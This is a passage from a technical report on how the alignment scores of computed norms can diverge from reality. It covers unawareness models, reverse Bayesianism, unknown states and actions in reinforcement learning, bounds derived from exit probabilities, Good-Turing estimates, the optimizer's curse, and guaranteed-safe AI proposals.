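Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty to using the same states to describe how the world might be for both the analyst and the agent. They sketch an alternative in which the agent has separate, less complete states where some statements are neither true nor false, but they do not claim that it is a useful theory of unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the theorem's significance, arguing that the 1998 paper does not establish its claim and that ordinary state spaces may be inadequate for only one of three notions of awareness.

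The theorem does not apply directly to an alignment score, because the score does not represent anyone's knowledge. It matters if a designer wants the model to represent what they may have missed. In the approach Dekel and colleagues sketch, the model would need both the designer's own states and a fuller set that only an outside observer could write down. The value function is defined on the designer's states, so the expected value in the alignment formula would still cover only those.

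### Revising probabilities after a discovery

Another option is to change the model when something new turns up. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot do this, because it only raises or lowers the probabilities of possibilities already in the model, according to how well each fits the evidence. A possibility with a probability of zero stays at zero, and one missing from the model has no probability to update.

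In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) construct states from actions and consequences, with each state specifying the consequence that every available action would have. Two actions and two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence increases this to 3² = 9, while a third action instead increases it to 2³ = 8. Columbus discovered a new consequence when he looked for a sea route to India and found a continent. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction was a new action, since people already knew about electricity and explosions but not this way of producing them.

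People can also discover a link between a known action and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not think that one could lead to the other. In Karni and Vierø's model, discovering such a link raises the probability of a state already on the list from zero to a positive number.

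Their rule for all these cases is that a discovery leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. For any two old states s and s′ that had a positive probability,

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(s')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s')}$$

If the discovery is a new action, each old state splits into a group of new ones, and the rule applies to the groups. The approach is called "reverse Bayesianism" because a Bayesian who rules out a possibility scales up the probabilities of the others by a common factor, whereas here the probabilities of the old possibilities are scaled down by a common factor to make room for a new one.

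For example, suppose a designer expects people to either pay a tax or hide income, and then learns that some will emigrate. The table uses invented scores and two possible probabilities of emigration.

| Response | Equality score | Probability before the discovery | If emigration has 10% | If emigration has 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.8 | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Hide income | 0.3 | 40% | 36% | 32% |
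| Emigrate | -0.5 | not listed | 10% | 20% |
| Expected score | | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Paying remains one and a half times as likely as hiding income. The rule does not provide the 10%, the 20% or the -0.5, so the designer must get them elsewhere. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same limitation, because it does not provide the starting probabilities. That is a fair comparison between the theories, but the new score in the table depends almost entirely on those three numbers.

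To use the rule, a designer would have to extend the value function to each newly discovered outcome and then recalculate the alignment formula. The 2019 version with equal weights already obeys the rule in a crude way. Adding a fourth outcome to three equally likely ones reduces the probability of each from 1/3 to 1/4 and leaves their ratios at 1. But it also gives the new outcome a probability of 1/4 without any evidence.

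The rule's main weakness is that a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. If people emigrate because no one in a neighbouring country asks about their money, hiding income may also be easier than the designer thought, and the ratio of 3 to 2 should change. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) allows for this by adding a step in which the person also conditions on what they have learned. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original result to discoveries that rule out some of the old states.

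Karni and Vierø also assume that a discovery does not change how a person ranks gambles over consequences they already knew about. An ontological shift can violate this assumption, since learning that one person owns three accounts may change the value of distributions already on the list.

The original theory applies only after the discovery. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) points out that the theory leaves out a person's beliefs about becoming aware of something. Later versions include these beliefs. Such a version could in principle use the person's choices to assign a utility to consequences that nobody can yet describe. In an alignment score, that utility would measure how much the designer fears or welcomes surprises, but would give no information about equality.

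### Agents that search for new actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process to a decision-maker who knows only some of the states and actions. It adds an explore action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the decision-maker didn't know about. For example, someone new to a video game may press only the arrow keys, unaware that the game also responds to eye movements in front of the webcam. For a chess player, exploring means thinking, which wastes time if it produces no new idea.

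Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on the discovery probability D(j, t), the chance that the t-th search in a state succeeds if j actions remain undiscovered there and all earlier searches have failed. When someone looks for the power button on a new phone, D rises with each failure because fewer places remain to check. When a mathematician looks for a proof, D may fall because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. If each search tests a random candidate, D stays constant.

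Halpern and colleagues prove that if the sum of D(1, t) over all future searches is infinite, the decision-maker can learn to perform almost as well as someone who knew every action from the start. They also prove that if the sum is finite, and no single search is certain to succeed, there are problems in which no method can guarantee this. The table gives the probability that a single undiscovered action remains undiscovered after a given number of searches, for three choices of D.

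| D(1, t) | Sum over all searches | After 10 searches | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | finite | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | infinite | 59.9% | 0.6% | almost 0% |

The first row is Halpern and colleagues' own example. The probability of failure after t searches is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is always above one half, so the decision-maker has less than an even chance of finding the better action, however many times they search. This is true even if they know that exactly one action is missing and how valuable it would be. Similarly, a mathematician may know the value of a proof that P ≠ NP, an open question in computer science, without being any closer to finding one.

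Learning can be slow even when the sum is infinite. If the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of searches, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required, but if it grows like the logarithm of that logarithm, the time is exponential.

Their algorithm, URMAX, stops exploring a state once the sum of D(1, t) reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With 100 states, a δ of 0.05 and a constant D of 0.05, this takes 180 searches per state. URMAX doesn't need the number of states or actions in advance, because it starts with low estimates and keeps increasing them, but it does need D.

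In an alignment model, the people subject to a norm would do much of the exploring, for example by looking for loopholes in a tax. The designer would let the set of actions A grow along a path instead of fixing it at the start. If taxpayers have a 5% chance of finding a particular loophole each month, there is about a 54% chance that they still haven't found it after a year. The tax's score would then depend on how long it has been in force. But a designer who hasn't thought of the loophole has no obvious way to estimate the 5%, or to specify the transitions that follow once someone uses it.

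Halpern and colleagues consider unknown states a minor difficulty compared with unknown actions, since a learner that arrives in a new state can try the known actions and observe the reward. This works because the environment supplies the reward, but a score for equality comes only from the designer's formula, which may not apply to the new state. The explore action also leaves the state unchanged, whereas people who test a loophole move real money. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the framework to robots, which may at first be unaware of most of their useful actions.

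In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a method that assigns an unknown state, when the agent first enters it, the average value of the states the agent already knows. If the known states are worth 2, 4 and 6, the new one starts at 4. The agent corrects this estimate as it gains experience. Zhu and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per episode, compared with the best possible policy, approaches zero as it continues to learn.

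Zhu and colleagues describe the average as a choice that respects a complete lack of knowledge. But their proof assumes something about the unknown states, a "homeland condition" under which these are, with high probability, no more valuable than the average known state. Their model also fixes the set of actions. They say the scenario had not been studied in reinforcement learning, although a 2010 model by Halpern and colleagues already let decision-makers discover both states and actions.

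Giving a new state the average score of the known states would be a poor rule for measuring alignment. If the alignment score is a plain average over states, discovering the new state would not change it. An agent's later rewards can correct a bad first guess, but in an alignment model the guess would remain until a person scored the state.

### Whether the formalism excludes an unknown future

Lehman and co-authors (2025) make a broader objection to such models. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reports their argument that the axioms of the Markov decision process exclude Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities. On this view, reinforcement learning is good at finding the best policy for a problem that someone has already defined, whereas biological evolution keeps producing solutions, niches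 and even goals that were not part of any original problem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* endorses the argument and concludes that an adaptive system needs both processes.

The objection applies only partly to the models with growing awareness. Their agents can handle states and actions missing from their initial lists, but Halpern and colleagues require a probability of discovery, and Zhu and colleagues require the homeland condition, so both still put some numerical limit on the unknown.

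Evolution is also a doubtful guide for serving a particular value. It has kept life going through many unforeseen changes, but most species died out, and those that survived did not preserve any goal a designer had chosen. Generating many varied norms could help a society find one that works in new conditions, but someone would still have to say what equality means in those conditions to decide which norms serve it.

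### Caution where the model is silent

Like the older algorithm it is based on, URMAX optimistically assumes that an action it has not tried enough times will lead to the highest possible reward, so it tries everything. When mistakes are serious, the opposite assumption is safer.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies caution to the value function. A designer writes a reward function for a robot, imagining a training environment with grass, dirt paths and a target. The robot then works in a place that also has lava. The designer never thought about lava, so the reward function assigns it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive through it.

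The robot instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this function, for this training environment, if each of them were the true one:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{written}, \text{training}) \propto P(\text{written} \mid \text{true}, \text{training})\, P(\text{true})$$

Rewards of -10, 0 and 10 for lava all fit equally well, because lava made no difference in training. A robot that plans for the worst of these candidates goes around the lava. To do this, it must represent lava as something different from dirt and grass, because it has no reason for caution if its sensors cannot distinguish lava from dirt. It must also know which environment the designer had in mind and assume that the written reward works well there.

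For an alignment score, the designer would replace the single value function with a set of functions that agree on all the familiar states. For instance, per-account and per-person measures of equality agree as long as everyone has one account. In the four-account example, the equalising norm raises the per-account score from 0.10 to 1.00 but lowers the per-person score from 0.60 to 0.50.

A cautious designer still has to choose between comparing the worst scores and looking for the worst change in score. The norm looks good when the lower score is taken each time, because the minimum rises from 0.10 to 0.50. But it looks slightly harmful if the designer takes the less favourable change, because equality between people falls by 0.10. The second comparison seems safer here, since it subtracts each score without the norm from the corresponding score with it before looking for the worst case.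 Both comparisons require a state that records who owns the accounts.

Cohen and Hutter extend caution to the model of the world in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent considers a set of world-models and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. A parameter controls the size of this set, and a larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. Such an agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it can defer to a mentor, who may be human. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause unprecedented events, even if its designers could not have specified which events to avoid. In the long run, it also does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

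Impact penalties also aim to prevent harms that nobody has specified, but they measure how far an action changes what the agent can reach or achieve. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids the unfamiliar because some plausible model predicts a bad result. A corresponding alignment score would take the minimum over a set M of possible transition systems:

$$\min_{m \in M}\; \mathbb{E}_m\big[f_v(\mathrm{out}(P_N))\big]$$

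Taking the minimum score across models would lower the score of a tax if one plausible model predicted mass emigration, even if the designer's preferred model did not. The guarantee for the agent depends on the true world being among the models it considers possible. This assumption is more plausible for a vast set of models than for a single list of states. Designers who compare five hand-written simulations of an economy can't rely on it, because all five may omit the same thing. Since the value function f is the same in every model, an effect that f does not score will not lower the minimum.

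### Norms that change during use

A designer can also accept that the first norm will be wrong in some cases, and plan to repair it. Many methods for creating norms automatically work at design time and assume a complete model of the agents' behaviour, such as a transition system, as *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) points out. The alignment measure belongs with these methods. Morales and colleagues (2015), by contrast, developed algorithms that create norms while a system is running, when the agents' behaviour leads to undesired states. The system still has to recognise an undesired state, though it doesn't have to predict how agents reach it.

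Dell'Anna and colleagues work from records of what agents did. Each record, called a trace, is a sequence of states labelled according to whether the system met its objective. Avoiding collisions is a typical objective, but a norm can't simply forbid them, because drivers don't choose to collide. If the recorded collisions happen when vehicles travel very fast, a norm can forbid high speeds.

A norm in this framework has a condition that triggers it, a state it prohibits or requires, and a deadline. For example, a prohibition might begin when a car enters a school zone, forbid speeds above 30, and end when the car leaves. The task is to find a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace violates. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that sometimes none exists, as with a good trace s₁, s₂, s₃ and a bad trace s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃, which differs only in repeating the first state.

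Finding a suitable norm is NP-complete. One can quickly check a proposed norm against the recorded traces, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a set of traces, so a fast method for finding norms would also solve 3SAT quickly. The number of possible norms grows rapidly with the number of properties. With three yes-or-no properties, there are 8 states, 256 different formulas and about 17 million ways to choose the three parts of a norm. With four properties, there are about 280 trillion ways.

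Users may already accept an existing norm, so Dell'Anna and colleagues also consider changing it as little as possible to fit the records. This problem is also NP-complete. That result describes the worst case, and they suggest looking for approximate norms and faster heuristics.

The labels let unmodelled harms influence a norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that the objective usually does not correspond directly to properties in the language of the norms. People can therefore label a trip as bad because of ice on the road, even if the records have no variable for ice. The revised norm still has to use the recorded properties, perhaps by forbidding a speed that is safe on a dry road. If two trips have identical records but only one ended in a crash, no norm can distinguish them, which is a sign that a variable is missing.

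A designer could use such records to calculate alignment too, by averaging the value function over the final states of observed paths instead of simulated ones. Observed paths include the effects of actions that the designer never listed, if the records capture those effects. But they exist only for norms that people have already lived under, so this method cannot replace a forecast for a new norm.

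### Breaking a norm, and deciding who fills the gaps

A repair made after an unforeseen case arises does not help the first person to face it. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that agents should understand the values behind a norm, so that they can recognise when to break it and how to do so with the least harm. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid a person lying in the road. In their approach, an agent compares arguments for and against each action by the values the action would promote or demote, and chooses according to its ranking of those values.

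Applying a prohibition in the alignment formula normally removes the forbidden transitions. A model of justified violation would keep them and let agents use them when the gain for the value is large enough. The score of "never cross a solid line" would then take into account the accidents that drivers avoid by crossing it. The model would have to assume in advance which values agents hold, how they rank them and how well they predict consequences. An agent that misjudges an unfamiliar situation may break a good norm for no benefit, and one that wants an excuse to break a norm can usually find a value that seems to justify it.

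Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of reward functions with employment contracts suggests a remedy that does not depend on each agent's judgement. Contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee every case, and describing and enforcing a clause for each case they do foresee would cost too much. Economists therefore study who should have the right to decide when the contract does not cover a case. The homeowner and the builder in the driveway example can renegotiate, or a court can settle the matter.

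The operator of a platform could similarly name a person or committee with the power to suspend a norm when something happens that the value function cannot score. The alignment formula has no term for this power, since it scores a fixed set of norms. To include it, a designer would have to add the committee to the model as another agent and predict its decisions in cases the designer has not thought of. It may be more practical to leave the committee out of the calculation and publish the score with the conditions under which the committee must step in.

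## How far a computed score limits the real one

How far the real alignment score could differ from a published one depends largely on the exit probability q, the probability that a real path enters a state the model does not list. The papers on the alignment measure do not derive a limit from q. The derivation below is original to this report and needs only the definition of the score and elementary probability.

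### The range of possible real scores

In Montes and Sierra's version, the computed score A is the expected score of the state in which a path ends. Suppose the model is right about the paths that never leave the listed states, so that these paths really do average A. The remaining paths, a share q of the total, have some unknown average score X, which must lie between -1 and 1 because every score does. The real score R is therefore

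$$R = (1-q)A + qX, \qquad (1-q)A - q \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-q)A + q$$

The equality norms in the simulated tax society scored 0.95. For that score, the limits are as follows.

| Exit probability q | Lowest real score | Highest real score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.911 | 0.951 |
| 10% | 0.755 | 0.955 |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.960 |
| 50% | -0.025 | 0.975 |

The range is always 2q wide. For a high score such as 0.95, most of the range lies below the score, because an unlisted state can be only slightly better than 0.95 but can be much worse.

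The real score is certain to be positive only if q is below A/(1 + A), which is about 49% here. For a computed score of 0.10, the threshold is 9%. A positive score is a weak test of these norms, since the society already scored 0.34 before they had any effect. Equality is certain to end up higher than it started only if q is below 31%.

This is a simple case of partial identification, an approach to incomplete data that Charles Manski developed from the late 1980s. If a tenth of the people in a survey don't answer a yes-or-no question and 60% of the others say yes, the true share of yes answers lies between 54% and 64%. Simulating more paths doesn't narrow the range for R, just as surveying more people at the same response rate doesn't narrow the range in this example.

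These limits are worst cases. The real score would reach the lower one only if every path that leaves the model ended with a score of -1, which for equality means that one person owns practically everything. A designer who is confident that the Gini index will stay below 0.5 can assume that X is at least 0. With q at 10%, the lowest possible real score then rises from 0.755 to 0.855. Assumptions like this narrow the range, but a reader who doubts them has no reason to accept the result.

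The limits can also be too narrow, because the paths that stay in the model may not be typical. If emigration is most likely in societies that would otherwise have ended up very equal, the remaining paths average less than A. Without any assumption about which paths leave, R can differ from A by up to 2q, within the bounds of -1 and 1. For A = 0.95 and q = 10%, this gives a range from 0.75 to 1. The range widens more for scores near 0, and a computed score of 0 gives -0.2 to 0.2 instead of -0.1 to 0.1.

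Large societies pose a further difficulty. The state in the tax example describes all 200 agents, so a single emigrant puts the whole society in an unlisted state. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance per step of doing something unlisted, the chance that at least one does so within ten steps is about 86%, and the limits become almost useless. Yet one departure from a society of 200 nearly equal people barely changes the Gini index. It makes more sense to count an exit only when a departure noticeably affects the score, and to allow for smaller departures separately.

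### Comparing two norms

Suppose one norm has a computed lead of d over another, and both have the same exit probability. In the worst case, the paths that leave the model end at -1 under the leading norm and at 1 under its rival. The real lead is then (1 - q)d - 2q, which is positive only if

$$q < \frac{d}{2+d}$$

In the tax society, the norms chosen for equality score 0.35 higher on equality than those chosen for fairness. This order is certain as long as q is below about 15%. The norms that maximise the lower of the two values score 0.74 for equality, and those that maximise their product score 0.71. Because this gap is just 0.03, the order is certain only if q is below 1.5%.

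The ranking is much safer if unlisted states are about equally good or bad under both norms. Their effects then cancel, and the lead only shrinks from d to (1 - q)d. This assumption may be reasonable for an earthquake, which has little to do with tax rates, but not for emigration, which a heavier tax may cause.

Norms can also differ in how often they lead people outside the model. If q were 20% for the equality norms and 5% for the fairness norms, the real equality score could be as low as 0.56 for the equality norms and as high as 0.62 for the fairness norms, so the computed lead of 0.35 would no longer guarantee their order.

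### Longer paths

A small chance of leaving the model at each step adds up. If this chance is p at every step, the exit probability over H steps is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^H$$

| Chance per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

Over the ten steps of the tax example, the lead of 0.35 remains certain if the model's chance of going wrong at each step is below about 1.6%, but the lead of 0.03 requires a chance of less than 0.15%. Extending a simulation to catch slow harms also gives the model more time to go wrong.

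Scoring every state along the path, instead of just the last one, reduces the exposure to exits, since the steps before an exit still count. With a 1% chance of an exit at each step, an average of 5.3% of the states visited in ten steps come at or after an exit, compared with 9.6% of final states. However, the score then gives less weight to the eventual outcome.

### When the list is complete but the probabilities are wrong

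A model can include every state and still misjudge how often each one occurs. Researchers in reinforcement learning bound the resulting error with the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Let e be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states at any step. If 70% of people pay a tax and 30% hide income, but the model uses 75% and 25%, then e is 0.05.

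Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap between the real and modelled distributions of states. At least a fraction 1 - e of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 - e)^H is left after H steps. Only the part outside the overlap can change the final score, and no two scores differ by more than 2. If the value function is correct, this gives

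$$|R - A| \;\le\; 2\big(1-(1-e)^H\big) \;\le\; 2He$$

With an e of 1% and ten steps, the exact limit is 0.19 and the simple one, 2He, is 0.20. With an e of 20%, the limits are 1.79 and 4. A limit of 4 is meaningless on a scale from -1 to 1, where two scores can differ by at most 2. Lobel and Parr trace this looseness to the older proofs' assumption that every step can add the same amount of new probability of error, so the total eventually exceeds 100%.

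They also prove that their version, which limits sums of rewards rather than a final score, cannot be tightened in general. In their example, a state worth 1 lasts forever in one model, while in the other it moves at a fixed rate into a permanent state worth 0. Leaving the list of states works the same way. If a designer adds a "something else" state to the model and gives it a probability of zero, a real exit chance of 1% per step gives an e of 1%. The lemma then gives the limit of 2q derived above.

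An error in the value function does less damage. If the formula's value for each final state is off by at most r, the score is off by at most r, however long the path. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise notes that errors in the reward are less severe than errors in the transitions. But r can be large, and in the earlier payment example, counting accounts instead of people changed the score by 0.50.

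A designer has to estimate e from data, because the lemma does not supply it. The survey also gives a version with an extra error term that depends on how far the behaviour under evaluation differs from the behaviour that produced the data. A new norm usually creates such a difference. If the norm changes tax rates, for example, a model fitted to taxpayers under the old rates may predict their behaviour poorly under the new ones. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that, since better analysis cannot shrink the gap, improvements have to come from how the model learns.

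### Estimating the exit probability from logs

Records of real paths give information about q, but a simulation does not, because it only produces states on its own list. As an example with invented figures, suppose an online apartment marketplace models bookings with three outcomes, then sorts 1,000 actual bookings by what happened.

| Outcome | Bookings | Listed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The stay goes as agreed | 700 | yes |
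| The guest cancels | 180 | yes |
| The host cancels | 70 | yes |
| Two parties arrive for the same dates | 30 | no |
| The apartment does not exist | 8 | no |
| Twelve other outcomes, once each | 12 | no |

Fifty of the 1,000 bookings had an unlisted outcome, so the estimate of q is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The designer can now add all the observed outcomes to the model, which leaves the probability that the next booking will end in a way nobody has recorded.

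The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, covers this remainder. In the form that *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses, it divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1000} = 1.2\%$$

If one removes a random booking from the log, the chance that its outcome appears nowhere else is exactly 12 in 1,000. The next booking should have an outcome new to the log about as often. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so an estimated q of 1.2% is not safely below the 1.5% maximum for a lead of 0.03.

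Even when a log contains no unlisted outcomes, its length limits how low a bound on q the designer can establish. About 19 independent paths without an exit are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that q is below 15%, but about 200 are needed to conclude that it is below 1.5%. The designer needs such a log for each norm in the comparison.

*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) works out the worst-case error of the Good-Turing estimate for a given number of observations and possible kinds, and cites applications to species counts, buried coins and simulations of molecules. *STADS* (2018) applies the method to software testing by treating a program's behaviours as species. A tester who feeds the program random inputs can then estimate how likely the next input is to trigger a new behaviour.

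The estimate assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source. A flood that ruins twelve bookings in one week violates this, because a single event then looks like a common outcome. The estimate also depends on how finely the designer sorts the outcomes. If every booking counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%, and if the only kinds are "paid" and "unpaid", it is almost certainly 0%. It makes sense to separate outcomes when the difference between them could change the value function's score, but a designer who has missed a relevant category will also sort the log without it.

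A new norm is a harder case, because it can give people reasons to do things they have never done. A log from before a ban on cancellations gives little evidence of how hosts will get around it. The marketplace could first try the ban on a small random group of bookings and estimate q from those, though hosts may need months to find the loopholes. Even a perfect estimate of q would not show how good or bad the unseen outcomes are.

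### Why the top-scoring norm is usually overrated

Choosing the norm with the best score introduces another error, even if each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because the selection favours options with positive errors. If three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the one with the highest estimate is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

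The effect shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler's paper first stated. Their correction (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54, instead of the original 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The effect also grows with the number of options, reaching about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 equally good ones.

Montes and Sierra's genetic search compares 100 candidates in each generation, for up to 500 generations, and the standard error of each score is at most 0.045. If 100 candidates were equally good and had errors this large, the top score would be about 0.11 too high. The actual errors are probably much smaller, because the distribution of wealth among 200 agents should vary little between simulations. But even a quarter of 0.11 would nearly equal the lead of 0.03 discussed above. The search also stops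 as soon as a candidate scores above 0.9, which again favours candidates whose sampled paths happened to score well.

Simulating the winner again on new random paths and reporting only the new score solves this part of the problem with little extra computation. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If norms of this type typically score 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the estimate for one norm is 0.74 with a standard error of 0.045, the corrected score is about 0.70.

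*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates that neither remedy helps if the model itself is wrong. In a tax version of one of its examples, the benefit rises in proportion to the tax rate, reaches 1 at a rate of 90%, and then falls to 0 at 100%. An analyst has unlimited, perfectly accurate data for all rates but fits a straight line through zero. The line has a slope of 0.95, so the analyst recommends a rate of 100% and predicts a benefit of 0.95, although the real benefit at that rate is 0.

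The line fits most of the data well, with a mean squared error of about 0.03. Moving the peak closer to 100% improves the fit further, but the recommendation is no less disastrous. New data would produce the same line. The error is confined to a small range of tax rates, but choosing the rate with the highest prediction selects a rate in that range. Bastani and colleagues show that more flexible models can fail too, because the usual methods for preventing overfitting distort predictions where data are scarce.

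They then tested the effect in a simulation of refugee placement, where programs assign refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. The standard method still showed gains of around 60%, in line with the 22% to 75% in published studies of real data. The published gains may still be real, and the researchers behind one of those studies have since established gains using a method without such a model. In a survey of *Management Science*, Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to choose a policy and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 relied on a model to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model for both steps.

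The search for value-aligned norms has the same structure, since it uses one simulation both to choose the norms and to score them. This also casts doubt on the assumption that competing norms have the same exit probability. If a simulation leaves out emigration, it will overrate the taxes that would cause the most emigration, and the search will tend to pick them. The chosen norm may therefore have a higher q than an ordinary candidate.

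Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating a policy with data from randomised decisions, using the cases in which the historical decision matches the new policy's choice. An operator could similarly assign several norms at random to separate groups of users and measure what happens. The result would then reflect effects that the simulation omits, as long as the operator records them. However, the method cannot evaluate a norm that nobody has tried. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests considering the later evaluation when choosing a policy, by trading some of the expected benefit for a better chance of confirming that the benefit is real.

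### Safety guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want much stronger assurances than a range of scores. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they propose AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof. Such a guarantee requires a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in the model.

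An alignment score can be part of such a specification. A designer might require at least a 95% probability that the final equality score exceeds 0.5. If the verifier proves this for a model with an exit probability of 10%, the real probability is at least 85%, no matter which paths leave the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues make the closed-world assumption an explicit condition. Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should err on the side of including too much. They also state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. This is the formula for staying on the list of states, with ε in place of p. With an ε of 1%, the guaranteed probability is 90% over ten steps, but only 0.004% over a thousand.

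Their treatment of human behaviour would improve most alignment models. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours without probabilities and having the verifier check every one. In the tax society, this would mean proving that equality stays high whether agents pay, evade or switch between the two. The result would no longer depend on exactly ten agents always evading, although a behaviour outside the set could still invalidate it.

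Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model adequately by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee appropriately. This works for uncertainty that the modellers can quantify, but they still need evidence for ε, which the model cannot provide. They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. That may be true, but such a model could be inside the AI system in a form that nobody can check, and the argument does little to help someone who has to predict how a town will respond to a tax.

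They also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is their best reply, and it applies equally to alignment scores. Someone who reads the code of the tax society can see that it leaves out emigration. Such an omission is harder to find in an expert's general impression that a tax is fair. Still, a reader may trust a proof or a precise score more than its assumptions justify.

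The main public attempt to develop these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple initially led. According to its revised plan of May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*), the programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions, but timely international agreement on this now seems less likely. The plan also moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership explained that they expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without the programme's help.

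The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites proposals quarterly, with the current cycle closing on 31 October 2026. The programme's applications start with cybersecurity, where the code determines most of what can happen, as it does on an online platform. The plan also covers physical systems such as energy grids. For these, Ammann includes monitoring during use, which checks whether new observations are consistent with the model and alerts people when they are not. The operator of a norm could use the same kind of check to count exits as they happen and update q, instead of relying on an estimate from before the norm took effect.

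## What agents do in simulated worlds and in real settings

Almost all the evidence for alignment scores comes from inside models. The main exception is the survey answers that Serramia and colleagues used, which cover only opinions about laws. None of the studies described so far compared a norm's alignment score with what happened when people lived under it.

### Learning the value function from choices

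A newer line of work tests a different part of the method, the value function. A designer normally writes it by hand, but a group at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid tries to learn it from choices. In the group's 2026 journal article, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the alignment of a path τ with a value v is a sum over its steps:

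$$A_v(\tau) = \sum_i R_v(s_i, a_i)$$

R_v(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. Every step receives a score, whereas Montes and Sierra score only the final state. Each person has a weight for each value and prefers the path with the highest weighted total.

In the article's example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city and a longer motorway. The city route scores -1.8 for efficiency and -2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores -2.1 and -1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of -5.6 for the city and -5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway even though it is less efficient. This result depends on the units, because if the designer measured sustainability on a scale half as large, the totals would be -4.6 and -4.8, and the same weights would favour the city.

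The article includes norms only through their effects on transitions (for example, breaking a rule may lead to a fine) and does not calculate a score for any norm. Its experiments test whether a program can recover a value function that somebody already has.

The program learns from pairs of paths. For each pair it receives a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much better one path serves the value:

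$$y = \frac{e^{A_v(\tau)}}{e^{A_v(\tau)} + e^{A_v(\tau')}}$$

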